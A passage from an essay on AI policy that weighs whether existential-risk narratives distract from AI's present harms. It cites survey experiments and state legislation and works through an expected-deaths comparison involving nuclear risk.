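The distraction claim has at least been tested on individuals. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how likely AI was to cause various outcomes and how much those outcomes would matter.

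The existential stories raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, which every group rated as more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, readers of the existential stories rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This pointed towards distraction, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment found no such drop.

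Five headlines can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage, and the participants in the experiments had no budget to divide. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that they don't show what happens to research funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Swoboda and colleagues find little sign of distraction in legislation. The governor of California, for example, signed bills against deepfakes in the same period that he vetoed one about catastrophic risks. One state's record isn't conclusive, but it shows that lawmakers can act on present harms while they argue about future ones.

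The objection does not fit pre-AGI routes well, because anyone worried about those routes would work on disinformation, surveillance and military AI, which are on Richards and colleagues' own list of neglected dangers. There may also be a practical reason to leave extinction out of the argument. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

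Even this work could distract from present harms. The man whom Buenos Aires police held for six days after a false match suffered a serious injustice, but his case adds nothing measurable to existential risk. If funders ranked projects only by the worked example above, they would pay for pathogen screening but not for legal help for people like him. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen avoid this mistake by treating long-term danger as an addition to the harm AI already does.

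Harm to people alive today often justifies action even without the long-term argument. If there is a 1 in 50 chance this century of a nuclear war that kills two billion people, and AI raises that chance by a fifth, AI adds eight million expected deaths. The extra 1 in 5,000 chance of an existential catastrophe would add at most 1.6 million among the eight billion people now alive. Someone who gives no weight to future generations, or who thinks humanity would always recover, would still have good reason to keep AI errors out of nuclear command. The existential estimate matters more when money is short and funders must choose between, say, protecting elections from deepfakes and screening orders for synthetic DNA.
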